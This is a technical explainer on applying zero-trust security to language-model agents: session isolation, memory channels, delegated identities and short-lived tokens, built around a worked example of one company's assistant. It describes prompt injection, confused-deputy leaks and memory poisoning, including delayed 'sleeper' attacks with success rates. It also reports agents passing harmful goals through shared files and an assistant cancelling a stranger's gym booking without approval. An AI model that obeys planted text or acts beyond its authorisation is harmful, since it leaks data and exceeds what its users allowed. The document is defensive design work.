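# Zero-trust architectures for language-model agents: isolating sessions and limiting access to memory

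## What zero trust is and why agents strain it

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no user, program or network location gets access by default. A zero-trust system checks every request for data or a service, regardless of where it comes from or what the requester did earlier. Security engineers developed the approach for office networks, where the requesters were people and programs running fixed code. Companies have since added language-model agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop so that they can call tools, such as a mailbox search or a database query, and act on the results. An agent with valid credentials can still work against the person it serves, because text it reads can redirect it. Security specialists disagree about how well zero trust protects against this.

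Suppose a company gives the same assistant to all 40 of its employees, who work in five teams of eight. The assistant reads email, searches customer records, sends email and remembers things from one session to the next. A session is one bounded run of the agent for one user and one purpose. Each employee has five sessions, so the company has 200 to keep apart. Ana is an account manager, and Ben is an outside contractor on her team. Most of the design problem is limiting what Ben's sessions, or a stranger who emails Ana, can get out of Ana's sessions.

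### From the perimeter to the single request

The older design put the defences at the edge. A firewall separated the company's network from the internet, and anyone who had logged in on the inside could reach many machines and files. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the reference text of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give two reasons why this stopped working. Companies no longer have a single edge to defend, since they run several internal networks, employ people at home and rent cloud services. And an attacker who gets past the edge can move easily from one machine to the next, which specialists call lateral movement. The alternative developed before it was called zero trust. The US Department of Defense had already published a plan for securing individual transactions instead of a perimeter when the Jericho Forum publicised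 the case against trust based on network location in 2004. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the analyst firm Forrester.

Under NIST's definition of zero trust, designers should treat the network as already compromised and make an accurate decision on each request. Each decision should follow least privilege, which means that a requester gets only the rights the current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Rose and colleagues compare an implicit trust zone to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed one security check and is considered equally trustworthy. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the zone should be made as small as possible by moving the check close to what it protects. Dividing a system into many small zones, with checks at the crossings, is called micro-segmentation.

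The NIST text lists seven tenets, with the caveat that few organisations will meet all of them in pure form. These bear most on agents:

- Access is per session. A requester gets access to one resource at a time, and a login to one resource does not open another. (NIST's "session" is a connection to a single resource. An agent session in the sense used above may contain dozens of those.)
- Policy is dynamic. The decision depends on the requester's identity and current state, on recent behaviour, on the time and on how sensitive the data are.
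- Checking continues after access begins. The system may authenticate and authorise again when the requester asks for something new, changes a resource or behaves oddly.
- Every data source counts as a resource. An agent's store of memories is a data source, so by this tenet it needs a gate of its own, just as the customer database does.

On a perimeter network, Ben, a contractor, could plug in his laptop at the next desk and reach much of what Ana's could. Under the NIST scheme, being on the team and the network doesn't by itself give him access to anything. He gets only the access his own task requires, and he may be unable even to discover that the other systems exist.

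Suppose now that Ana's session asks for a customer record. In the NIST design the request takes this path:

1. It arrives at a policy enforcement point, a gateway in front of the database. The database accepts no connection by any other route.
2. The enforcement point forwards it to the policy decision point. This has two parts, a policy engine that decides and a policy administrator that carries the decision out.
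3. The policy engine compares the request with what it has on file: Ana's attributes and rights, the state of her device, the requirements attached to the record, current reports of attacks. It grants or denies access and logs the result.
4. After a grant, the policy administrator generates a credential for this connection and configures the enforcement point to open the path. After a denial, it tells the enforcement point to shut the connection.
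5. The enforcement point monitors the connection and ends it on a time-out, at the end of the work or on a security alert.

The messages in steps 2 to 4 travel on a control channel that ordinary applications cannot reach directly, so a hijacked application has no easy way to influence the component that evaluates it.

### The parts of an agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that works on a person's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does everything else.

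When Ana asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives to produce its next output. The context holds the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, Ana's request and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The model responds with a tool call, which is only text that names the mailbox search and the terms to search for. The harness parses the call, runs the search with real credentials and appends the messages it finds to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until it produces a reply for Ana instead of another call. The context disappears when the session ends. Only what the harness has saved in persistent memory, a store outside the model, can come back in a later session.

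A tool call has no effect until the harness executes it, so an enforcement point can sit outside the model and check the call before it is executed. The loop also puts a stranger's email in the same text as Ana's request.

### Why the model cannot guard the gate

A language model has no separate channel for commands, which makes it hard to protect an agent by instructing or training its model to disregard commands that turn up in an email. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs without a surname, explains the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a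 command. No equivalent exists for a language model, because it predicts the next token from one undivided sequence.

The corresponding attack on a model is prompt injection, which got its name in 2022. In this attack, the agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. David C thinks engineers may never eliminate it. Filters that look for suspicious text, training that ranks instructions above data, and tags that mark which parts are data can all lower the odds of a successful attack. But in his account, they add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one built in.

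Reducing the chance that a model follows a hostile message is useful, but it isn't enough to control access. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor which refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still lets the attacker through 1% of the time. If a model follows one hostile message in a hundred, and each attempt is independent of the rest, a mailing to all 40 employees succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With a hundred attempts, the probability rises to 63%. Assuming independence probably understates the risk, because attackers can revise their wording after a failure and use optimisation methods to find inputs that look harmless. It is also impossible to prove that a model will always apply a rule, as engineers can for some conventional components.

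Training the model to ignore every instruction in what it reads would also break things that users want. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise an entry on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the entry depends on another one and summarises both. Text on a web page has changed the agent's task in a way that helps the user. Similarly, a tool's documentation is useful only if it influences the agent. These cases differ from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but in current agents the origin of an instruction is hard to establish.

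Security engineers call this failure a confused deputy, meaning that an attacker gets a program with more rights than he has to use those rights on his behalf. Suppose a stranger sends Ana a message, and her morning summary brings it into the session's context. Text in the message leads the model to look up customer records and email them to an outside address. These requests pass at the gateway because the session is Ana's, she may read those records, and her assistant may send email. Every check on the NIST path gives the correct answer, but the records still leave the company. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, uses nearly the same case to show that access rights can be technically correct while an agent leaks data. Christodorescu and colleagues collect eleven attacks on real agent products, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, and stress that the attackers needed little technical sophistication.

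David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He wants designers to focus mainly on deterministic software that limits what the system can do, and to consider dropping the language model where the remaining risk is too high. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. This would severely restrict Ana's assistant, because once a stranger's email had entered her session, the assistant could no longer search customer records. Answering outside email with the customer's record at hand is a large part of what an account manager would want an assistant for.

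Rose and colleagues already gave a version of this warning in NIST's text, noting that an attacker might trick a software agent that administers network security into doing something the attacker has no right to do. They left open how such an agent should prove its own identity, and NIST has since taken up that question in a project on agent identity.

### The dispute over fit

Government agencies hold that the old principles still apply to agents. Six agencies from five countries back the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The summary from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, recommends managing the risks of agents within existing cybersecurity frameworks and giving no agent broad or unrestricted access. According to Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning*, the guidance lists the confused deputy among the risks of excessive privilege and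 gives the example of a procurement agent with wide access to financial systems.

The academic version of this position is more ambitious. In *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey systems in which several language models cooperate, and apply each zero-trust principle to them. In their version, the system validates every data request, tool call and message between models, grants access task by task, and monitors for abnormal behaviour. They also call for formal verification of each input and output, which looks out of reach. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences on top of a probabilistic model may be impossible, and it is unclear what would count as a proof that an email contains no instructions.

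*The Agent Identity Problem*, which Valenzuela wrote for the training organisation SANS, sets out the most practical scheme. A proxy between the agent and its tools acts as the NIST enforcement point and checks each action against a scope the company wrote before deployment. If the scope covers only reading documents and drafting replies, the proxy blocks an attempt to post passwords to an outside address, whatever the model has read. Valenzuela concedes that a hijacked agent can pass every check on identity, device and network source. The scope check makes up for this only when the agent's job is narrow. Ana's assistant is allowed to send email, so the proxy as described would let the stolen records through unless the scope also restricted the email's contents and recipients.

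Critics say that zero-trust principles assume a more predictable subject than an agent. Resilient Cyber, reviewing Anthropic's zero-trust guide for agents, observes that a conventional program makes the calls its code contains, whereas even an agent's developers cannot fully predict what it will do with a tool. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI breaks zero trust. Here's how to fix it* argues that a check must therefore cover the reason for a request as well as its source. An agent can cause this kind of trouble without an attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for a user. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo.

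Chris Webber argues in Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security* that actions that are each authorised for a single agent can be destructive in combination. Webber is a marketing executive at Teleport, which sells the controls he finds missing, so his verdict that zero trust falls short deserves some scepticism, but he is right about combined actions. If each of the company's 200 sessions may look up a few customers, together they can copy the whole customer list without making a forbidden request.

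Zero trust has a partial answer to the misuse of legitimate rights, contrary to the strong form of the criticism. In the NIST text, Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials can still reach whatever the account can reach, but they propose a policy engine that considers a requester's history. If someone in a personnel department normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and then opens more than 100, the engine can raise an alert, whereas one that judged each request in isolation would not detect the change. But this remedy requires normal behaviour to be stable. Ana's assistant might open three records on Monday and sixty on Tuesday because she asked for something different, and the hostile email may be designed to obtain only one. Valenzuela seems to recognise the difficulty. He writes that the behavioural signatures of people and service accounts do not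 transfer cleanly to agents, but still recommends building behavioural baselines for agents.

A better objection is that it is hard to know what the policy should allow. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose and its code can be analyzed, but an agent's task depends on what the user asks for. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on a particular GitLab entry. Least privilege then means allowing the agent only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the same entry, the right permissions change. Clearing the context before working out the new permissions is safe but discards the work so far, while keeping it means the system infers those permissions from material that includes a stranger's text.

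Both camps still recommend much the same controls: a distinct identity for each agent, narrow rights, and enforcement outside the model. Despite its doubts about predictability, Resilient Cyber concludes that the principles remain valid. The airport comparison suggests why. An agent's context is an implicit trust zone. It holds Ana's request, the stranger's email and a note from last month's session together, and no enforcement point can work inside it because only the model operates there. Ordinary software can control what enters the context and what the session may do afterwards. Zero trust then applies at the level of the session, which means keeping each context small and separate and basing every decision on both whose session it is and what has already entered its context. These limits hold even when the model behaves unpredictably, but they are hardest to set when a session needs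 a stranger's email and a customer's record for the same task.

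## Listing what can pass from one session to another

Keeping each context small and separate only works if the designer knows what connects one session to the next. During a session, the agent may save a note, write a file or leave a draft in a mailbox, and a later session can read any of these. The designer therefore starts by listing every channel that outlives a session or connects two of them.

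The designer lists channels rather than pairs of sessions, because the company's 200 sessions form 19,900 pairs, too many to review one at a time. A memory store that belongs to Ana alone connects her five sessions (10 pairs), a folder that her team of eight shares connects 40 sessions (780 pairs), and a customer database open to everyone connects all 200. For each channel, the designer records who can write to it, who can read from it and whether untrusted text can get in. The last answer is easy to get wrong because outside text often arrives indirectly. For example, strangers have no direct access to Ana's memory store, but their text can still reach it through the notes a model saves after reading their emails.

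### What belongs on the list

Persistent memory is the obvious item, and it usually has several ways in. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four, according to what starts the write and what decides its content:

- Some text tells the agent to store something, and it does, even if the text came from a web page and not from the user.
- The harness gives the model a standing policy, such as saving relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies.
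- The model summarises the conversation when the context fills up or the session ends, and the harness keeps the summary.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure, called a skill, and loads it when a similar task comes up.

Only the first of these needs an explicit command to save, which a filter might recognise. In the other cases the model decides what to keep, and a false statement can look like any other useful fact. Dash and colleagues tested attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, in which the attacker could only place text in material the agent would read, such as web pages, emails and tool results. About half the attacks succeeded on average, and the agent that wrote and retrieved memories more readily was easier to exploit.

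Files belong on the list even when the agent has a separate memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on agents instructed to pursue harmful goals. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, and when the experimenters disabled the memory interface, some passed the goals on through shared files. Tool accounts also belong on the list, because two sessions that log in to the same mailbox or database account can each find the drafts, filters and records the other left.

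Caches are a less visible channel. Some systems save the model's internal working state for a piece of text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which a model made different decisions when it used the saved state than when it processed the same visible text afresh, because the saved state carried information from the context in which the system had built it. A reviewer who reads only the text can miss this information. Logs hold copies of nearly everything, and they become a channel when an agent reads them, for example to diagnose a fault.

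Messages between agents are the best measured of these channels. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) list seven places where private data can escape: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and generated files. They measured three of them in systems where one agent hands out subtasks to others. Private data leaked through final answers in 27.2% of runs, through shared memory in 46.7% and through messages between agents in 68.8%. At least one of the three leaked in 68.9% of runs, so an auditor who read only the final answers would have missed the leak in about 42% of all runs. In a healthcare workflow they audited, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing.

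El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak whenever an agent passes on a field that the task didn't require, even if nobody outside the system sees it. They also tested models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation, which are now old. Their results are a good reason to put internal messages on the list, but they don't measure how often a current system would expose data to an outsider.

### From writing to deletion

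*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, expresses the basic cycle as two functions. After session *t*, the memory becomes

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

where τ_t is the record of everything that happened in the session, and U stands for whatever extracting, merging or rewriting the memory system does. Before the next session starts, the harness retrieves

c_{t+1} = ρ(M_t, x_{t+1})

where x_{t+1} is the user's new request and ρ is the search. The record τ_t includes tool results. An email that Ana's session has read is therefore an input to M_t, and it can reach any later session through the search.

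Lin and colleagues divide the life of a stored item into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. Suppose an email tells Ana that a customer's invoices should go to a new address, and her assistant saves the address. At the write phase, the question is whether anyone authorized to change a billing address approved it. At the store phase, the memory system may obscure where the address came from by merging the note with others or distilling it into a general lesson. Lin and colleagues warn that this can also give the note higher priority in searches and make it seem more authoritative.

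Weeks later, Ana asks her assistant to send an invoice. The search retrieves the note because it resembles her request, and the address ends up in a tool call. If the assistant has also copied the note to the team's folder, Ben's sessions may use it too. The original email is no longer in any context, so a filter that inspects what the current session has read from outside will find nothing.

Deleting the note may not remove the address, since copies can survive in summaries, search indexes, logs and shared stores. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records which sources the model could see when it wrote each derived memory, and makes that memory unreadable when someone deletes one of those sources. In a test on ten long conversations, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories if the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% if it had worked through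 four turns at a time. Accuracy on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the four-turn method. A designer who expects to delete things should therefore keep summaries narrow and record their sources in the inventory.

### Disclosure, hostile influence and accident

A channel can fail by disclosure, when someone reads what they shouldn't. For example, Ben's session might retrieve a note about one of Ana's private accounts. Lin and colleagues summarise the MemLeak study, which traced this fault to searches over a pool of several users' memories. A channel can also fail by hostile influence, when an outsider's text changes what a later session does. The false billing address is an example, and it can cause harm even if nothing confidential leaks.

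Accidental contamination occurs when a note that was right for one user or task changes the result of another, or when the system distorts a note while storing it. In one test that Lin and colleagues report, stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

The designer should record these failures separately because a control for one can miss the others. Checking who owns a note keeps Ana's notes from Ben, but the false address passes that check because it is in Ana's own store. A filter for malicious text might catch some planted notes, but it isn't designed to stop a genuine note that ends up in the wrong place.

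Attackers need less access than they did in the early work on hostile influence. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who could insert entries into the agent's memory or knowledge base, knew how its search represented text and could rely on a trigger phrase appearing in the user's request. Poisoning under 0.1% of the entries let the attack reach its goal in 63% of cases. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), known as MINJA, assumed only an ordinary user, whose queries got the agent to write the bad records itself. The attack planted records in 98.2% of attempts and changed the agent's reasoning in 76.8%, but it required all users to share one memory bank. *MemoryDojo* and Dash and colleagues do not assume shared memory, and their attacker only supplies material that the agent reads. At Ana's company,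 MINJA would require someone in Ben's position and a shared memory bank, whereas the newer attacks would require only Ana's email address.

### Attacks that wait for a later request

An agent that resists a hostile instruction when it first reads it may still save the instruction and follow it later. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, call this a Sleeper Attack and compare it with attacks that act at once. They ran their benchmark's 1,896 test cases on seven models. In the direct version, the agent reads hostile text in a tool result, and the harm must occur during the same request. In the delayed versions, the text enters the conversation history, the memory or a skill, and a harmless second request triggers it.

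The planted text works in one of three ways. It can hold an instruction for later, or an instruction with details missing, which the agent must first get from the user. It can also replace a stored fact, so that the agent does what the user asked with the wrong account number or address. Fixed rules decided whether each attack had succeeded by checking the agent's tool calls and their arguments, and two human annotators who reviewed 100 cases agreed with each other on 97% of those decisions. These are the average success rates over the seven models:

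| What the planted text does | Same request | Later, from conversation | Later, from memory | Later, from a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an instruction for later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Has the agent ask the user for missing details | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Replaces a stored fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

GPT-5.4 followed 3.7% of the direct instructions and none of those left in the conversation, but about 35% of those it later encountered in memory or a skill. A test of direct prompt injection alone would have made the model look fairly safe. Users may not notice the attack either. In one run, a user asked for coffee shops, and the agent requested the names of a private code repository and a collaborator, gave the collaborator access, and then returned a list of coffee shops.

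Part of the gap may come from the test's design. The direct and delayed attacks use different wording, so timing is not the only difference between them. The harness also tells the agent to review its whole memory at the start of each request, which gives a planted note a better chance than a selective search would. A language model simulated the tools, but Li and colleagues repeated the attack in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working file, database and web tools. It succeeded there in 40.0% of 150 tasks with one model and 39.3% with another, so the simulation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. None of the seven models in the main test is newer than March 2026.

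In the main test, both requests belong to one session, so the results don't show what a session boundary would stop. Starting a new session would remove the conversation history but leave memory and skills in place. Li and colleagues tested the effect on two models by taking cases in which the agent had saved the hostile text without acting on it, then sending another harmless request in a new session. Among cases where the write had gone through, the attack success rate for Qwen3.5-Plus rose from 41.0% to 85.6% with delayed instructions in memory and from 60.7% to 94.3% with false facts. For the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash, the rates rose from 8.5% to 18.3% and from 27.6% to 57.1%. The higher rates count success in either session, but the second attempt needed no new hostile text. For attacks stored in skills, the rate rose by at most about four percentage points.

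The best of the three defences tested used a second model to check tool results and proposed writes. Across four of the models, it cut the average attack success rate from 31.8% to 16.4%, so roughly one attack in six still succeeded.

### The inventory for Ana and Ben

Suppose each employee's assistant has its own memory, each team shares a folder, and an assistant can hand work to a colleague's assistant. The table lists the channels that can carry information into or out of Ana's sessions, with the most dangerous combination in bold.

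| Channel | Who writes | Who reads | Can untrusted text enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana's inbox** | **Anyone with her address** | **Ana's sessions** | **Yes, directly** |
| **Ana's memory entries, summaries and skills** | **The model, through the harness** | **Ana's later sessions** | **Yes, from anything a session has read** |
| **Outgoing email** | **Ana's sessions** | **Any recipient** | **Yes, and customer data can leave** |
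| Drafts and filters in Ana's mail account | Ana and her sessions | Ana and her later sessions | Yes, when a draft quotes a message |
| Team folder | Eight employees, including Ben, and their sessions | The same eight and their sessions | Yes, in attachments and pasted text |
| Customer records | Employees and their sessions | Every session with access | Yes, in free-text notes |
| Caches | The harness or the model's provider | Any session that reuses the saved state | Yes, if the cached text contained it |
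| Logs | The harness | Administrators and any agent that diagnoses faults | Yes, as copies |
| Messages between assistants | The assistant that hands over the work | The assistant that receives it | Yes, if the sender has read any |

If Ana's assistant had no persistent memory, a stranger's email could do harm only in the session that opened it. The harness could guard against that by blocking outgoing mail once a session had read outside text. With memory, one session can read the email on Monday and save a note, and another can load the note on Thursday and send customer records to an outside address. The second session has opened no outside email, so the block doesn't apply to it.

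Removing any of the three bold rows would break this chain, but Ana needs to receive and answer mail, and the company introduced the memory because it reduces her workload. Instead, the harness can attach a label, which security engineers call taint, to mark the note's untrusted origin. Any session that loads the note then has the same limits on sending as the session that opened the email. The other channels need the label too, because the note could also travel through a draft or a file in the team folder.

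## Giving each session its own identity and short-lived credentials

The harness can restrict a session that has read a stranger's email only if the mail server and the customer database can distinguish that session from Ana's other four and from Ana herself, which they often can't. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described companies repeating old mistakes with agents. Employees share their passwords with agents, and developers give agents long-lived keys because that is often the fastest way to get something working. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it.

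The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, similarly proposes a short-lived, unique identity for each agent. At Ana's company, this has to mean an identity for each session, because all 200 sessions run the same assistant and a shared identity would not separate Ana's work from Ben's.

### Three ways to log an agent in

The company could let the assistant use each employee's own credentials. It could have every session share a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Or it could issue each session a delegated identity, which names both the session and the employee it acts for. Suppose the database holds 480 customer records, and Ana may read only the 12 she manages.

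| | Ana's own credentials | Shared service account | Delegated session identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the database log | Ana | The assistant | One session, acting for Ana |
| Records a thief could read | Ana's 12 | All 480 | Those the task needs, perhaps one |
| Effect of cancelling the credential | Locks Ana out too | Stops all 200 sessions | Stops one session |

If the assistant uses Ana's credentials, the log shows her name whether she opened a record or the assistant did. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security vendor Xage, says in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* that such a log also doesn't show whether the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. This helps attackers because, according to Enterprise Security Tech, a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments or modify contracts while looking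 legitimate in the audit log.

A shared account at least makes it possible to tell people's actions from software's in the log. But it needs the combined rights of everyone it serves, so the database can no longer block Ben from reading a record that only Ana may read. The harness has to do all of that filtering, and one bug in it could expose 480 records to any session.

The delegated identity limits the damage best, but it takes the most work to build. The company needs a service that issues the credentials, and each tool, or a gateway in front of it, has to be able to process a credential that names two parties. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warned NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. A shared account might be enough for a pilot that only reads public documents. Ana's assistant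 reads customer data and sends email, which justifies the extra work.

### Starting a session

Suppose customer 17 disputes a bill, and Ana asks her assistant to settle the matter. The company's systems go through these steps before the assistant can open the customer's record:

1. **Prove which software is running.** An identity service checks properties of the new process, such as which program it is and which machine it runs on. Engineers call this attestation. The best-known framework for it is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). As Forkast explains, SPIFFE bases identity on what the program is and where it runs, and not on its network location or a shared secret.
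2. **Issue a certificate.** The identity service signs a short-lived document that links a name, say "assistant, session 83", to a public key. The harness holds the matching private key. It can prove that it is session 83 by signing a challenge with the private key, which never has to leave the machine.
3. **Bind the session to Ana.** She has already logged in, and the company's login service has issued a signed token, a small piece of data that confirms who she is. The harness takes her name from this token and never from the text in the context, since anyone can write "this is Ana" in an email.
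4. **Exchange her login for something narrower.** The harness sends Ana's token and the session's own credential to an authorisation server. It asks for a new token that works only at the customer database and only for reading customer 17's record. The server verifies both credentials, applies the company's policy and issues the token.
5. **Present the token.** The gateway in front of the database checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the rights, then forwards the request. The mail server would reject this token, so the session needs another one to send email.

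*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE as one way to handle the first two steps. For the token, it points to OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to another. OAuth has an extension for the exchange in step 4, and Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* bases delegation for agents on such exchanges.

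The OAuth extension allows the exchange to use either impersonation, where the new token names only Ana, or delegation, where it names Ana as the user and session 83 as the party acting for her. With impersonation, the database would not receive the session's identity, even though the company had already established it. The authorisation server should therefore issue an agent a token only if the token names both the user and the session.

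### Working out what the session may do

The token should carry only the rights that three separate lists have in common:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is what the user may do, and A is the agent's ceiling, the most the company lets this assistant do for anyone. T is the grant for the current task, and E is the set of effective rights. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask the assistant to settle customer 17's dispute and issue a refund if one is due. Ben's contract covers two other customers.

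| Right | Ana | Ben | Assistant's ceiling | Task's grant | Ana's session | Ben's session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer 17's record | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Read the other 11 records Ana manages | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Email customer 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Issue a refund | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Ben's session can't open the record because Ben can't open it himself. Ana's session can't read her other customers' records because this task doesn't need them. She has to issue the refund herself because the company doesn't allow the assistant to issue refunds on anyone's behalf.

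The task's grant is the hardest list to write because it changes with every request, and Booth and colleagues leave open how to write it. The intersection limits the damage from a mistake. If the harness uses a language model to propose T and the model proposes far too much, Ana's session still gets nothing outside U ∩ A, which includes 12 records rather than 480. The harness should also settle T before the session reads any outside text, so a stranger's email can't influence the proposal.

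Asking Ana to approve every additional right isn't a good substitute, because agents that ask too often teach people to approve requests just to make them stop. The NIST post compares this to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "approve". The post mentions having the user approve a plan once, before the work starts, as one way to reduce the number of prompts.

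Narrow access is hard to grant with older OAuth tokens because their scopes are coarse labels such as "read customers". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the harness specify one record and one action. But even precise rights can cause problems when combined. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined answer. The intersection rule doesn't settle this because it applies to each right separately.

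When a session hands part of its work to another agent, the receiving agent may get only a subset of the session's rights:

E_child ⊆ E_parent

Ana's session might start a sub-agent to find the disputed charge and give it permission to read customer 17's record but not to send email. If text in the record misleads the sub-agent, the sub-agent cannot email the data out. It can still return a false answer to Ana's session, which can send email, so the harness has to treat the answer as untrusted.

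The subset rule must also hold between employees. Suppose Ben's assistant asks Ana's assistant to look up customer 17. If Ana's assistant uses the rights it has when it works for Ana, Ben receives a record he isn't allowed to open, which makes Ana's assistant a confused deputy. Work that Ben starts should run with Ben's rights, whichever assistant does it. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to pass information about whose rights apply along a chain of people and agents, so that rights shrink at each handover.

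### Keeping secrets where the model can't read them

Anything in the model's context can end up in a reply, a saved note or a log. Tokens and keys therefore belong in a credential broker, a separate program that stores them and uses them on the session's behalf. The model's tool call contains the customer's number but no credential. The harness passes the call to the broker, which adds the right token and sends the request to the gateway, and the model gets back only the record.

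Project Navi, a small firm that responded to NIST's concept paper, proposes a three-container version for software-development agents. One container holds the agent, which the design treats as untrusted. A second holds a hardened broker, and a third holds a privileged runner.

A company that sets up a broker also has to remove stray copies of its secrets. The NIST post reports that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, text files and logs, and warns that an agent may look for these orphaned credentials when its own rights are too narrow for the job. Agents can also ask users for secrets. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent request more information from the user during a task. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but the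 harness should also block requests for passwords, because a hijacked agent can ignore the warning.

The broker prevents the theft of a credential but not its misuse. A hijacked model can still use the database token, without seeing it, by sending the broker requests to fetch records. The broker should therefore hold tokens for one session at a time, or at least verify which session sent each request, so that it doesn't become another shared service account.

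### How long a token should last

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A token stolen at a random moment in its lifetime has, on average, half that lifetime left, so an 8-hour token gives the thief 4 hours and a 15-minute token gives 7.5 minutes. But someone who can intercept tokens as the server issues them gets the full 15 minutes, and an attacker who controls the broker can keep collecting new ones.

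A thief with 7.5 minutes left on a token for the shared service account could copy 450 of the company's 480 records at one record per second. A delegated token for customer 17 would expose only one record, however long it lasted. So against a fast attacker, narrow rights protect more than short lifetimes do. A short lifetime helps most when an attacker gets the token late, for example by finding it in yesterday's log.

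The company can also use Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the server ties a token to a private key and the sender has to sign each request with that key. A thief who finds only the token in a log can't use it. According to the NIST post, DPoP and similar protocols can mitigate many kinds of token theft.

Cancelling a token before it expires is called revocation, and its speed depends on how the gateway checks tokens. If the authorisation server issues a 15-minute token at 9:50 and the security team cancels session 83 at 10:00, a gateway that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token until 10:05. A gateway that checks every request with the server will reject the token at once, but each request takes longer, and all work stops if the server goes down. A reasonable compromise is to check with the server before sending email or changing data, and to rely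 on the short lifetime for ordinary reads. Cancelling a session must also cancel its sub-agents' tokens, and no sub-agent's token should outlast its parent's. Revocation cannot recover data that the session has already sent out.

Short-lived tokens have to be renewed during long tasks. An eight-hour task with 15-minute tokens needs 32 of them for each tool, so the broker has to renew 31 times. This adds little load, since the authorisation server would handle only about 13 renewals a minute per tool if all 200 sessions ran at once. Failed renewals are more of a concern. If each renewal fails independently once in a thousand attempts, about 3% of eight-hour tasks will hit a failure, possibly halfway through a change to a record. The broker can avoid most of these interruptions by renewing a few minutes early and trying again if the first attempt fails.

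Renewal also lets the server recalculate the intersection. If Ben's contract ends at noon, the server refuses his session's next renewal, and the session loses access by 12:15 at the latest. This works only if the server looks up his current rights instead of copying them from the old token. The task's grant also needs a fixed end, or the broker could keep renewing a "15-minute" token for months. When a task runs overnight, Ana's login may expire before the work is done, so the company has to decide in advance how long her delegation lasts after that. The credential that authorises renewal lasts longer than the tokens, which makes it the most valuable secret in the broker.

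### Agyn's certificates

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that implements much of this design. Each running agent serves one user and one task. When a user posts a message and no agent is running for that conversation, the platform looks up the secrets the agent needs, requests a new network identity and starts the agent in its own group of containers. The agent gets its own certificate at startup. When the agent calls a platform service, the certificate identifies it before any application code runs. A gateway then passes that identity to every service that handles the request. Access rules limit the agent to the services it needs.

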